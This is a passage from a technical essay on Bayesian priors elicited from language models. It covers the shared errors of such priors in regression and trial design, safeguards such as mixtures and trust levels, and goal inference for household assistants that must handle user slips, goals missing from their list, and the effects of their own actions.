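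*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) has a small example that shows how the two tools differ. Eight earlier trials with 179 placebo patients gave a Beta(11,32) prior for the response rate, with a mean of 26%. In the new trial, one of six placebo patients responded, which fits the prior well. The paper also considers a hypothetical case where four responded. The table gives the estimated response rate in both cases, with $a_0$ = 0.5 and $w_R$ = 0.2 as illustrative settings. The power prior estimates treat Beta(11,32) as a uniform prior plus 41 old patients, 10 of whom responded.

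| Prior | One of six responds | Four of six respond |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(11,32), unmodified | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| Power prior, $a_0$ = 0.5 | 24.6% | 35.1% |
| Robust mixture, $w_R$ = 0.2 | 24.5% | 45.1% |
| Beta(1,1) only | 25.0% | 62.5% |

When the old and new data agree, choosing between the mixture and the power prior makes little difference. When the data conflict, the mixture moves much further toward the new data than the power prior does. Four responses have probability 0.043 under the old prior and 0.143 under the uniform one, so observing four raises the weight of the mixture's uniform part from 0.2 to 0.45. Observing one response instead lowers that weight from 0.2 to 0.10. The power prior's exponent stays at 0.5 in both cases.

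### What the language models knew

Zou and Liu prompted language models for a best guess and a standard deviation for each coefficient, which together define a normal distribution. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 three times for each of five benchmarks, and used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model, for all six benchmarks and every later test. The six benchmarks were California house prices (once with real prices and once with simulated ones), diabetes, breast cancer, New York house sales, and an artificial problem with random coefficients. For each, they fitted the regression to a small random sample, usually 20 to 100 rows, and measured the prediction error on other rows.

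They compared the results with those of priors centered on zero, which start by assuming that no feature matters. The comparison is demanding because some of these priors adapt their width to the data. The table shows the change in error with 20 rows of data, relative to the best zero-centered prior. The New York priors come from Gemini and the others from Claude.

| Benchmark | Change in error | 95% interval |
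|---|---|---|
| New York house sales | −5.8% | −8.0 to −3.5 |
| California, simulated prices | −3.2% | −5.0 to −1.5 |
| Diabetes | −0.8% | −1.8 to +0.3 |
| California, real prices | +25.1% | +5.5 to +48.2 |

A few extreme test points cause the bad result for real California prices. Among test points within the range of the training data, Claude's prior had the lowest error. Elsewhere, its advantage shrinks as data accumulate. In New York, its advantage over the best zero-centered prior fell from 3.4% with 35 rows to 2.2% with 50, and was gone by 100.

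Some of these datasets appear in hundreds of tutorials, so a model might remember the answers. The researchers ran several controls for this. When they hid the feature names, Claude returned the same prior every time, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so its useful information comes from the names. But a model would also need the names to remember a tutorial, so this control can't distinguish knowledge from memory. The New York data can at least partly distinguish them, because the 1,434 sales were recorded between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the models' training data end. The model can't have memorized those sales, though it may well have learned from older ones that larger houses cost more.

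In another control, the researchers gave the New York features neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. Gemini's guesses followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffles. A prior built from one of these shuffles made predictions 10% worse than a plain prior centered on zero. But when the columns kept their real names and only the descriptions moved, the guesses barely changed on 17 of 28 problems. A model apparently relies mostly on a feature's name when the name and description conflict.

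Finally, Zou and Liu wrote three problems whose coefficients follow from a formula in physics or economics that the prompt didn't mention. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave exactly zero to every irrelevant one, but got the sizes wrong. So the models seem much more reliable about which features matter and in which direction than about how much they matter.

### How long a wrong guess keeps helping

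Even a wrong prior can help when there are very few data, because the estimate without it is so noisy. Suppose a language model's guess for a coefficient is off by δ and its prior has variance τ². There are $n$ observations with noise variance σ², and the features are uncorrelated. The data alone then give an estimate with an expected squared error of σ²/$n$. With the prior, the estimate is a weighted average of the guess and the data, in which the guess has weight

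$$w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\tau^2}$$

Its expected squared error is

$$w^2\delta^2+(1-w)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term is the part of the model's mistake that survives the averaging, and the other is the remaining noise. The prior helps if the sum is at most σ²/$n$. Moving the noise terms to one side gives $w^2\delta^2\le w(2-w)\sigma^2/n$, and dividing by $w^2$ gives

$$\delta^2\le\left(\frac{2}{w}-1\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+2\tau^2$$

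After multiplying by $n$, this is Zou and Liu's crossover condition:

$$n(\delta^2-2\tau^2)\le\sigma^2$$

If σ² = 1, τ² = 0.1 and δ = 0.6, then δ² − 2τ² = 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16, so the prior helps when $n$ is at most 1/0.16 = 6.25.

| Observations | Expected squared error with the prior | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.149 | 0.143 |
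| 20 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

The prior saves a great deal at first, starts to do harm at the seventh observation, and hardly matters by the hundredth.

If δ² is at most 2τ², the bracket is zero or negative and the prior helps at every sample size. So a wrong guess does harm only if it is overconfident, missing by more than about 1.4 of its own standard deviations. Tempering reduces overconfidence because raising a normal distribution to the power λ leaves its center unchanged and divides its variance by λ. With λ = 0.5, τ² becomes 0.2, and the guess in the example never does harm. But tempering also makes accurate guesses less helpful. If δ had been zero, it would have raised the error after six observations from 0.023 to 0.050.

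The condition compares the language model's prior with using no prior at all, which is an easy standard to meet. The prior can also be compared with one that has the same variance but is centered on zero. Both reduce noise equally, so at every sample size, the better one is whichever is centered closer to the true coefficient.

### Asking again adds almost nothing

Asking a model how sure it is did not work well as a check on overconfidence, and neither did asking it many times and seeing how much its answers varied. The models' 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the model and the dataset. Claude's intervals contained all ten coefficients for diabetes but only four of ten for breast cancer, where Gemini's contained one. Zou and Liu also cite a 2026 study by Hobor and colleagues, in which 95% intervals from eleven language models contained the true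 value only 9% to 44% of the time.

Repeated asking fails because the answers share their errors. Zou and Liu subtracted the true coefficients from each answer and correlated the remaining errors. The correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99, whether the answers came from repeated draws, paraphrased prompts or models from different companies. To see what this does to an average, suppose $K$ answers each have error variance $v$ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of their average has variance

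$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

If the errors were independent, averaging 20 answers would cut the variance to 5% of $v$. With ρ = 0.95, it cuts the variance only to 95%, about as much as 1.05 independent answers would. This is a rough guide because Zou and Liu measured their correlations across the coefficients of each problem. They also tested averaging directly with Gemini and found that it didn't help. Going from one answer to 20 changed the distance between the averaged guess and the truth from 1.15 to 1.16 on simulated California prices and left it at 0.72 on diabetes.

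Averaging the answers doesn't help, and multiplying them together as if they were independent does harm, because the combined prior gets narrower with every answer while its center stays wrong. On the diabetes data, the share of coefficients inside its 90% intervals fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20. On simulated California prices, it fell from 42% to zero. The geometric average that Huang recommends avoids this narrowing because its weights sum to 1, so twenty copies of one prior combine into that same prior, but it can't correct an error that all the answers share.

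Much of the shared error arises because the models tended to report a feature's overall association with the outcome, whereas a regression coefficient measures the association with the other features held fixed. For example, houses with more bathrooms cost more, but they are also bigger, and an extra bathroom adds less to the price of a house of the same size. This mismatch accounted for 97% of the squared error on simulated California prices. Telling Gemini to hold the other features fixed and giving it the correlations between features barely helped. The mismatch can't be the only cause of the shared error, though, since the errors on the random-coefficient problem remained highly correlated after the researchers removed it.

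A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, was much more accurate on the simulated California prices, but its errors still correlated at 0.96 with those of the other two. Correlation measures whether errors vary together, regardless of their size. So a better model can improve a prior, but agreement between models is no evidence that the prior is right. The test with 20 draws used only Gemini Flash-Lite, and no one has yet tested whether frontier models from different companies share their errors to the same degree.

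### A trust level, a gate and a mixture

The alternative is to let the data judge the prior. Zou and Liu's data-set trust level keeps the model's guesses, discards its standard deviations, and chooses the variance τ² that makes the observed data most probable. With $p$ uncorrelated features, guesses $m_j$ and data-only estimates $z_j$, this is

$$\hat\tau^2=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}(z_j-m_j)^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

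If the guesses were perfect, noise alone would make the average squared gap between the guesses and the data σ²/$n$, which is 0.05 with σ² = 1 and 20 rows. If the actual average is 0.05 or less, the estimates equal the guesses. If it is 0.20, τ² is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and each estimate moves three-quarters of the way from the guess to the data. This is in effect tempering with λ estimated from the data.

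Zou and Liu tested this on the problem with random coefficients, where a language model's knowledge can't help. With 20 rows and Claude's own standard deviations, its prior raised the log loss by 0.095 compared with a zero-centered prior of variance 1. Setting the trust level from the data reduced that increase to 0.023, and a robust mixture whose weights depend on the evidence reduced it to 0.010. Compared with a much wider zero-centered prior, only the version with Claude's own standard deviations raised the loss, so the size of the harm depends on the prior used for comparison. On the three benchmarks where the guesses helped, the models' own standard deviations did 0.5% to 2.5% better than those set from the data.

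The hard gate, a cruder method, first estimates the coefficients with a zero-centered prior. It accepts the language model's prior if the model's guesses are at least as close to that estimate as zero is, and otherwise uses the zero-centered prior alone. The researchers fixed this rule before choosing any outside datasets. They then used selection rules to pick 18 distinct problems, and Gemini Flash-Lite supplied all the language-model priors.

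With 20 rows, Gemini's prior beat the best zero-centered prior on six of the 18 problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. On eight, the difference was small or uncertain. On the other four, Gemini's prior was worse by 8.8% to 57%, although two of these were artificial datasets whose descriptions were unrelated to how the numbers were generated. The table shows how the gate and the mixture performed on five of the problems. Relative regret is how much larger a method's error was than the lowest error among four options: always using the zero-centered prior of variance 1, always using Gemini's prior, the gate, and the mixture.

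| Dataset (20 rows) | Gemini's prior against the best zero-centered one | Samples in which the gate accepted it | Gate's regret | Mixture's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Efficiency | −7.4% | 85% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| BNG-pharynx | −2.9% | 2.5% | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| Air Quality | +17.5% | 100% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| space_ga | +8.8% | 68% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| pollen | +57.4% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The gate correctly rejected the terrible pollen prior every time, but it accepted the harmful Air Quality prior in every sample. The outcome in Air Quality is humidity, which two of the features almost determine. The true coefficients are therefore large, and a guess can be far from them yet still closer to them than zero is. The gate's largest regret came from rejecting a helpful prior on BNG-pharynx.

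The mixture's regret never exceeded 7.5% on any outside dataset, with 20 or 50 rows. It avoids the gate's worst mistakes because it doesn't have to choose one prior. On the random-coefficient problem, it still gave the language model's component about 54% of the weight, because so few rows couldn't fully rule that component out, but this did little harm. The mixture also kept about 90% of the available gain on diabetes and New York. On the four main regression benchmarks, however, its errors were almost identical to those obtained with the trust level set by the data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the choice of variance, with the vague component adding protection when the guesses are very wrong.

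A language model's prior can do more than 7.5% harm, because the regret calculation leaves out the zero-centered priors that adapt to the data, which were often the best choice. On one of the two artificial datasets, BNG-echoMonths, the mixture had zero regret, but the published figures imply that its error was about 9% larger than that of the best adaptive prior. A designer who only wants good predictions could often skip the language model. The three safeguards also can't detect a prior that is biased in the same direction as the data, because they test the prior by its agreement with those data.

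### A trial with 66 fewer patients?

Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) report a much more hopeful result in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* They used Llama 3.3 and MedGemma, a medical model, to write priors for the number of adverse events per patient in a prostate cancer trial, with data from 468 patients at 125 sites. The priors are for two parameters that describe how the event rate varies between sites. According to the paper, all the language-model priors beat a standard prior based on earlier trials, and the trial would have needed about 66 fewer patients with them.

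The paper's results don't support the first claim. Five of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and temperature (which sets how random the model's answers are) scored better than the standard prior, one tied and six scored worse. The best combination beat the standard prior by 0.12 in log predictive density, a measure of how probable the held-out data were, but the standard deviation of scores across test folds was about 0.3 to 0.7.

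The 66 patients come from a further experiment with that best combination. It scored −4.093 with 80% of the training data (262 patients), slightly above the standard prior's −4.103 with all 328. The difference of 0.01 is about a tenth of the standard deviation across repetitions, and Arai and colleagues didn't report how the standard prior performed with 262 patients. The language-model prior scored no better with all the data than with 80%, so perhaps the last 66 patients would have added little under any prior. A prior can't contribute much when about a hundred sites are available to estimate two parameters.

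The study averaged five answers per setting to make the priors stable. At the lowest temperature, Llama's answers didn't vary. Zou and Liu found strongly shared errors in their tests, so this stability isn't evidence of accuracy. The two studies are compatible. A language model's prior may help in some trials, but this study doesn't show that it reduces the number of patients needed.

### From coefficients to goals

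The results on shared errors probably carry over to goals. A designer who asks a language model twenty times how likely a user is to want broth, or asks three companies' models, learns how consistent the answers are but little about whether they are right. The models may even all answer the wrong question in the same way, such as by reporting what people usually drink when asked about this user. Unreliable stated confidence matters even more for goals, because a goal prior consists entirely of stated probabilities. If models predict the direction of an effect better than its size, they may also be better at ranking breakfasts than at distinguishing a probability of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. That last point is a guess, because the study didn't test goals.

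The crossover formula doesn't apply to guesses about goals. Coefficients are continuous, so a guess can be off by 0.6 and still be a useful starting point, and an estimate can settle halfway between the guess and the data. Broth and coffee are separate goals with no distance or midpoint between them. A wrong guess about a coefficient can help at first and do harm later, because the alternative at first is a wild estimate from one or two observations. But for someone who wants broth, the original kitchen prior is worse than equal probabilities before the first action and after every later one, and the gap closes only as the evidence becomes overwhelming.

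An assistant would also need many mornings or many users to estimate the trust level λ from data. A regression with eight coefficients allows eight comparisons between guess and data, but a single breakfast has one goal, so it allows only one.

A person's actions also depend on one another, unlike the rows of a regression, which are separate observations such as different house sales. In the kitchen example, two informative actions cut the mixture's weight on the language model's prior from 0.80 to 0.37. If the second action just completes the first, the weight should fall only to 0.67, and an assistant that counts both as separate evidence will give up on the language model too early.

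## People who make mistakes, and goals missing from the list

When a person's behavior contradicts the guess about their goal because they made a mistake, the guess should hardly change. A half-asleep person who wants coffee can pick up the wrong jar, and everything they then do with it looks like evidence that they want a different drink. In other cases, the behavior fits neither the guess nor any alternative on the list because the person's real goal is missing from it. Shifting probability from one listed goal to another, such as from coffee to broth, would then still leave the model with a wrong guess.

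### A slip that lasts three actions

A slip is an action that doesn't serve the person's goal because the person made a mistake. Suppose the coffee drinker in the kitchen example picks up the bouillon powder instead of the instant coffee, opens the jar and spoons some powder into a cup. If each of these actions has a Bayes factor of 5 in favor of broth, the three together have a factor of 125, and the odds of coffee to broth fall from 900 to about 7. But the person made only one mistake. Someone who believes they are holding the coffee will open the jar and spoon out powder as readily as someone who wants broth. The chain rule of probability takes this into account:

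$$P(a_1,a_2,a_3\mid g)=P(a_1\mid g)\,P(a_2\mid a_1,g)\,P(a_3\mid a_1,a_2,g)$$

The first action is five times as probable for someone who wants broth as for someone who wants coffee. Once the person is holding the wrong jar, the other two actions are equally probable under both goals, so each has a Bayes factor of 1. The whole sequence therefore has a factor of 5. The odds stay at 180 to 1, and the probability of coffee stays at 0.896 instead of falling to 0.801.

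The usual softmax model gets this wrong, even though it recomputes the probabilities in each new situation, because it assumes that people know what situation they are in. A coffee drinker who knew they were holding bouillon would do best to put it back, so the model treats opening the jar as a second mistake and using the spoon as a third.

An observer usually can't tell whether the person has noticed. Let $u$ be the share of coffee drinkers with the wrong jar who don't notice. They take each further step with probability 0.5, as broth drinkers do, and the others take it with probability 0.1. The Bayes factor for the three actions is then

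$$\frac{0.5^3}{0.1\,[\,u\times 0.5^2+(1-u)\times 0.1^2\,]}$$

| Share who don't notice ($u$) | Bayes factor for broth | Odds, coffee to broth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 180 to 1 |
| Half | 9.6 | 94 to 1 |
| One in ten | 37 | 24 to 1 |
| None | 125 | 7.2 to 1 |

Even if only one person in ten fails to notice, the three actions are much weaker evidence than they seem.

### Observers who allow for mistakes

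*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a program that infers people's goals by assuming they plan only a few steps ahead. The modeled person searches for a route to the goal until reaching a random limit on the search, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. SIPS keeps many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It extends them as the person acts and gives more weight to those that predicted what the person did. Because one plan covers several actions, SIPS can treat a series of bad moves as the result of a single bad plan.

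One test used a maze in which the player wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten runs, six of which included detours or failures, and judged what the player wanted. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgments. A Boltzmann model correlated at 0.51, although it had the complete runs in advance. In one run, the Boltzmann model kept favoring the yellow gem after the player had turned back for a second key, because it treats undoing an earlier move as ordinary noise.

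SIPS and the Boltzmann model with advance access are closer in accuracy than in agreement with human observers. The researchers measured how often each method ranked the true goal first in four types of problem. SIPS was ahead in three of the four after a quarter of the actions, but the Boltzmann model was ahead in all four after three-quarters. The runs with mistakes also came from SIPS's own model of planning, which should have helped it. On mazes and word puzzles that five real people had solved, SIPS was right 79% and 73% of the time, respectively, after three-quarters of the actions.

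*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* adds two kinds of error to this model. The person sometimes takes a different action from the one they planned, and the goal can become temporarily garbled, as when someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" builds "paer". At the rate that best fits the human judgments, a garbled goal lasts five steps on average. An error that lasts this long is more like the mistake with the wrong jar than random noise in each action would be.

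In one maze, a player who wants the red gem uses up a key on the first of two doors and gets stuck at the second. Human observers favored the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though the player could no longer reach it. The Boltzmann model shifted its estimate toward the yellow gem, the only one the player could still get without a key. It also counted "paer" as progress toward "reap", which takes fewer steps to build from there. Across all runs, the full model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people in the maze and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the word puzzle.

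Modeling several kinds of mistake didn't always help. In mazes where the only errors were a few false steps, simpler models matched people slightly better. The Boltzmann model also did well on word puzzles in which the person could fix a bad plan in one or two moves. Human observers also don't seem to need to diagnose the error correctly. In the word puzzle, participants identified mistaken actions correctly only 20% of the time but were still good at inferring the goal.

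Neither study used a language-model prior. When the prior is strong, allowing for mistakes has a drawback, because almost anything unusual can count as a typical user's error. In the kitchen example, the odds stay at 180 to 1 against broth when a real broth drinker picks up the bouillon, opens it and spoons it out, just as they do for the sleepy coffee drinker.

### Telling a slip from an unusual wish

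To tell a mistake from a goal missing from the list, an assistant can check whether the person corrects the action, whether they repeat it on other days, and how much effort they put into it.

Suppose the person looks into the cup and puts the bouillon back, which has probability 0.5 if they want coffee and 0.1 if they want broth. This raises the odds of coffee from 180 to 1 back to 900 to 1. An assistant that had counted three separate actions would raise the odds only from 7 to 1 to 36 to 1. It would remain far less sure of coffee than it was at the start, although the person has fixed the mistake.

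Repetition is informative because actions on different mornings don't usually follow from the same mistake. If the user wants the same drink every day, reaching for the bouillon on five mornings has a Bayes factor of 5⁵, or 3,125, which makes broth the better guess by 3.5 to 1. Five actions with one jar on one morning may have a factor of only 5. This test fails if the mistake has a lasting cause, such as someone having swapped two similar jars.

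People tend to notice a mistaken action before they have put much effort into it, so a lot of effort makes that kind of mistake unlikely. It can't rule out a mistaken plan, such as a misremembered recipe. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* gives the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. If they turn back after one step, an observer might assume a mistaken action, but if they first walk to the bus stop, a mistaken plan is more likely.

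### Do language models expect mistakes?

When a language model supplies the likelihoods, its assumptions about people determine how much a mistake affects the guess about a person's goal. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and other models with a large dataset of human decisions. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory, in which a person always picks the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people had chosen. This was true both when the models simulated people's choices and when they predicted them.

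On a second dataset, which tested what observers infer from other people's decisions, the models' inferences correlated highly with those of human observers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' inferences match the human expectation that other people will act rationally. This makes the models good at predicting what an observer would infer, but it may also make them too quick to interpret a user's mistakes as deliberate choices.

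In the softmax model, this error corresponds to a β that is too high. If the kitchen assistant uses β = 3, each informative action has a Bayes factor of 20, and a single slip lowers the odds of coffee over broth from 900:1 to 45:1. If the assistant also treats the three actions with the jar as independent, it favors broth by 9:1. These figures only illustrate the direction of the error, since the study didn't measure how models interpret actions in a kitchen.

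Most of the evidence on later models concerns how they choose for themselves. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that two models, one of them from DeepSeek, chose far more consistently than people and stayed close to expected value. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), frontier reasoning models made nearly rational choices about risk, while conversational models were about as decisive as people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that more advanced models give more human-like answers about preferences, but often rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A model that chooses rationally could still predict other people's mistakes well, so these results don't show whether later models do. A later study, described in Priyadarshini's news item *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, found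 the bias in strategic situations, which suggests that it isn't limited to the models Liu and colleagues tested.

Language models can also commit to one goal too early. Some of the problems Gusmão and colleagues used involved robots that move cargo, with about seven candidate goals each. After half of the actions, GPT-5.4 named an average of 1.1 goals as most likely, and these included the right one 26% of the time. A method that counts unavoidable steps narrowed the list just as far and was right 73% of the time. In its explanation for a block-stacking problem with 30% of the actions visible, GPT-5.4 narrowed the list to four goals, including the right one, and then settled on a single goal. A model can rank one goal first without giving it a high probability, but the researchers also found overconfidence in the models' explanations. However, the models wrote those explanations after giving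 their probabilities, so the explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

### When every listed goal fits badly

Now take the user who wants poached eggs, which aren't on the list, and suppose they add vinegar to a pan of water. If this has probability 0.02 under all four drinks, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{coffee}\mid a)=\frac{0.90\times0.02}{0.90\times0.02+0.10\times0.02}=0.90$$

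The posterior probability of coffee stays at 0.90, and would still be 0.90 after ten such actions, because it depends only on how the listed goals compare with one another. The assistant must also check whether any of those goals predicts the behavior well.

A low probability doesn't by itself prove a bad fit. If a kitchen offers a hundred reasonable moves, even a sensible one may have a probability of 0.02. The assistant needs something to compare it with, so it could add a goal called "something else" that makes all moves equally probable. With ten possible moves, each has a probability of 0.1 under this goal, five times the vinegar's probability under the drink goals. If "something else" starts at 0.01, three such actions raise its odds from 1 to 99 to 125 to 99, which gives it a probability of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for coffee. The odds of coffee to broth are still 900 to 1, but the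 assistant now has a good reason to make neither.

Poor fit can also mean that the observer missed some of the person's actions. In most problems, Gusmão and colleagues showed the models a random selection of the actions, and the prompt didn't explain that steps could be missing. In one problem, GPT-OSS labeled the actions as breaking the rules and gave all goals the same probability. Qwen 3.5, another small open model, sometimes called the sequence impossible and stopped there. An assistant should therefore consider whether the person did something out of view before it concludes that the goal is missing from the list.

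### Checking the model before the prior

Statisticians also have to decide whether to blame the prior or the rest of the model. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) recommends first checking the *sampling model*, the assumptions about how the data arise. In goal inference, these are the listed goals and how probable each goal makes the person's actions. The sampling model fails if the data are surprising under every possibility it allows. The analyst should look for a *prior-data conflict* only if the sampling model passes. Such a conflict occurs when some possibility explains the data well but the prior gives it almost no probability.

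The order matters because a prior only distributes probability among the explanations in the model. If none of them works, the prior can't favor the right one. More data will eventually overcome a bad prior, but it can't fix a bad model.

To check the prior, Evans and Moshonov summarize the data in a statistic $t$ and calculate the probability of each value before seeing the data:

$$m(t)=\sum_g P(g)\,P(t\mid g)$$

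They then add up $m(t)$ over all values no more probable than the observed one. A small total is a sign of conflict. In their example, a Beta(5,20) prior puts the success rate at about 20%. Nine successes in ten attempts give a total of 0.0001, which is a clear conflict. One success in ten gives 0.74.

For the kitchen, let $t$ be the number of telling actions among the first five, and suppose all five point to broth. A broth drinker does this with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.031, which is uncommon but not alarming. At least one listed goal therefore explains the behavior. Under the full prior, the probability is 0.001 × 0.031 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 0.00004. No other count is less probable, so the total is also 0.00004, and the prior conflicts with the data. With the vinegar, the model would already have failed, and tempering the prior or mixing it with another wouldn't help.

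Even an accurate prior would produce such a morning about once in 24,000, so a conflict doesn't prove that the prior is wrong. Bayes' rule has also largely resolved this conflict, since broth now has a probability of 0.76. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) points out that a conflict may need no response when the data overwhelm the prior. It also describes an approach in which the analyst prepares a hierarchy of priors in advance and moves up it until the conflict disappears. An assistant's designer could likewise prepare several tempered priors, which is safer than inventing a correction to fit a single strange morning. The best reason to change the prior would be that such mornings happen much more often than once in 24,000 across many users.

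The check on the sampling model also needs some tolerance. Evans and Moshonov note that a large amount of data can reveal deviations too small to matter. No real person follows a softmax rule exactly, so an assistant with months of records will eventually find that its model of behavior is false. The errors matter only if they are large enough to change what the assistant does.

### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

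Robots often learn from people who push them out of the way or guide their arms. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm down because they want the cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things a person might care about doesn't include distance from the table. A standard method would still pick whichever listed preference fits the push best.

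Their solution is to infer β along with the preference θ instead of fixing it. After a human input $u$, the belief becomes

$$b'(\theta,\beta)\propto P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's *situational confidence*. High values of β become more probable when some preference θ explains the input well. If none does, low values become more probable for every θ, because a low β allows for almost any input. A low β also makes the input about equally probable under every θ, so the robot learns little from it.

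A kitchen example with only two values of β shows the effect. At β = ln 5, the best of six moves has probability 0.5 and the others 0.1 each, while at β = 0 every move has probability 1/6. Suppose the assistant starts with a 90% belief in the higher value. A move that is best for broth but not for coffee would then have a Bayes factor of 4.4 in favor of broth. If the user first makes five moves that aren't best for any listed drink, each multiplies the odds of β = 0 by 5/3, and the assistant's belief in the higher value falls to 41%. A move that is best for broth but not for coffee then has a Bayes factor of only 2.2.

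Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and corrections. They acknowledge that a missing preference can look like slight noise if a listed one explains the input fairly well, which is more likely when the list is long. The robot may then need many different corrections before it becomes clear that no single preference explains them all.

The robot also can't tell from a low β whether the person is careless or wants something the robot has never considered. Learning less from the input is reasonable if the person is careless. But if the person wants something new to the robot, learning less prevents a wrong conclusion while leaving the robot's old behavior in place, despite the person's correction. This would be especially dangerous if the correction were a command to stop.

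### Adding goals and removing them

Another response to poor fit is to look for new goals. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) have a language model do this for a shopping assistant and a simulated home robot. The program calculates how probable a remark is under a goal by having the language model play a person with that goal and reading off the probability it gives to the remark. The list of goals also includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model plays a person without any stated goal.

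If the unspecified goal explains a remark best, the program prompts the language model for new goals, adds them to the list and recalculates the probabilities. For example, if the list contains cocoa and noodles and the user asks for something refreshing, neither explains the request as well as the unspecified goal does. The unspecified goal resembles the "something else" goal above, but here the program responds to a poor fit by extending the list.

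This trigger is sensible but has two problems. A language model that plays a person without a stated goal will probably play a typical person, so the comparison may work less well for unusual users. The model has also read the conversation when it proposes a new goal, so that goal is likely to fit the conversation well. If the new goal starts with the same prior probability as the others, remarks the model had already seen will inflate its probability. The new goal should start with a lower prior and gain probability if it predicts what the user says next.

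The program also removes goals to save time, because each one requires more calls to the language model. After every round, the language model lists goals to drop, and the program also removes any goal that has ranked last for more than a set number of rounds. This second rule could easily eliminate a rare goal. In the kitchen, broth ranks last both before and after the first telling action, and overtakes hot chocolate only at the second. A rule that removed goals after two rounds in last place would drop broth just before it moved up. Because some goal always ranks last, the rule could also remove a fairly likely one, such as a goal with a probability of 0.45 on a list of two.

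Removing a goal gives it probability zero, so a program that removes goals needs a way to bring them back. SIPS, the program by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, can reintroduce a discarded goal that seems close to the situation the person has now reached. Ma and colleagues' program can bring a goal back only if the language model proposes it again.

### Behavior the assistant caused

Once an assistant starts to help, part of what it observes is a reaction to its own actions. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), the assistant models the user as having a joint plan for both of them. An outside observer can learn about that plan from either partner's actions. But the paper notes that if the assistant treats its own actions as evidence in the same way, it may infer from its own inaction that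 the user wants something that requires no help.

The correct update uses the likelihood of the human's actions only. If $a^h$ are the human's actions, $a^r$ the assistant's, and $s_t$ the situation at step $t$, then in a simplified form without speech

$$P(g\mid a^h,\mathrm{do}(a^r))\propto P(g)\prod_t P(a^h_t\mid s_t,g)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a^r)$ means that the assistant chose those actions, so they carry no information about the goal. They still affect the result through $s_t$, because the user acts in the situation the assistant created.

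Suppose the assistant in the kitchen turns on the coffee machine, warms some milk and sets out a mug. If it counts each of its own steps as evidence for coffee, with a factor of 5, the odds of coffee over broth rise from 900 to 112,500 before the user has done anything. The user would then have to take eight actions that suggest broth, instead of five, before the assistant considered broth more likely.

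This fix doesn't cover users who go along with a mistake. If the coffee is ready, someone who wanted broth may drink it to avoid waste or a fuss. Suppose people who wanted coffee accept it with probability 0.9 and people who wanted broth accept it with probability 0.45. Acceptance then has a Bayes factor of only 2 in favor of coffee, while refusal has a factor of 0.55/0.1 = 5.5 in favor of broth. If both groups accepted equally often, acceptance would not be evidence for either goal. A planner built on the assumption that people always pursue their original goal would treat every accepted cup as strong evidence that the user wanted coffee.

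In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) measured what happens when users can react to a robot that moves objects around three simulated homes to prepare for what the user will do next. GPT-4o mini plays one user and decides whether to accept each move, undo it or put the object somewhere else. A second, scripted user never undoes anything and takes objects from wherever the robot left them.

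Two earlier systems, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had scored above 0.6 out of 1 on recorded behavior. With the reacting user, they scored 0.216 and 0.002. The table shows the actions each system saved the user, minus those needed to undo its mistakes, as a percentage of the actions the user would have taken alone. GAP is Patel and Chernova's system.

| System | Reacting user | Scripted user |
|---|---|---|
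| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o mini choosing the moves directly | −174.5% | 19.5% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of the user's next moves | 44.4% | 51.3% |

GPT-4o mini's common sense seems to save a fifth of the work when the user is scripted, but it almost triples the work when the user can object. Testing with a user who tolerates everything can therefore make a poor assistant look useful. However, GPT-4o mini may undo more than real people would, and Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users should validate the simulation.

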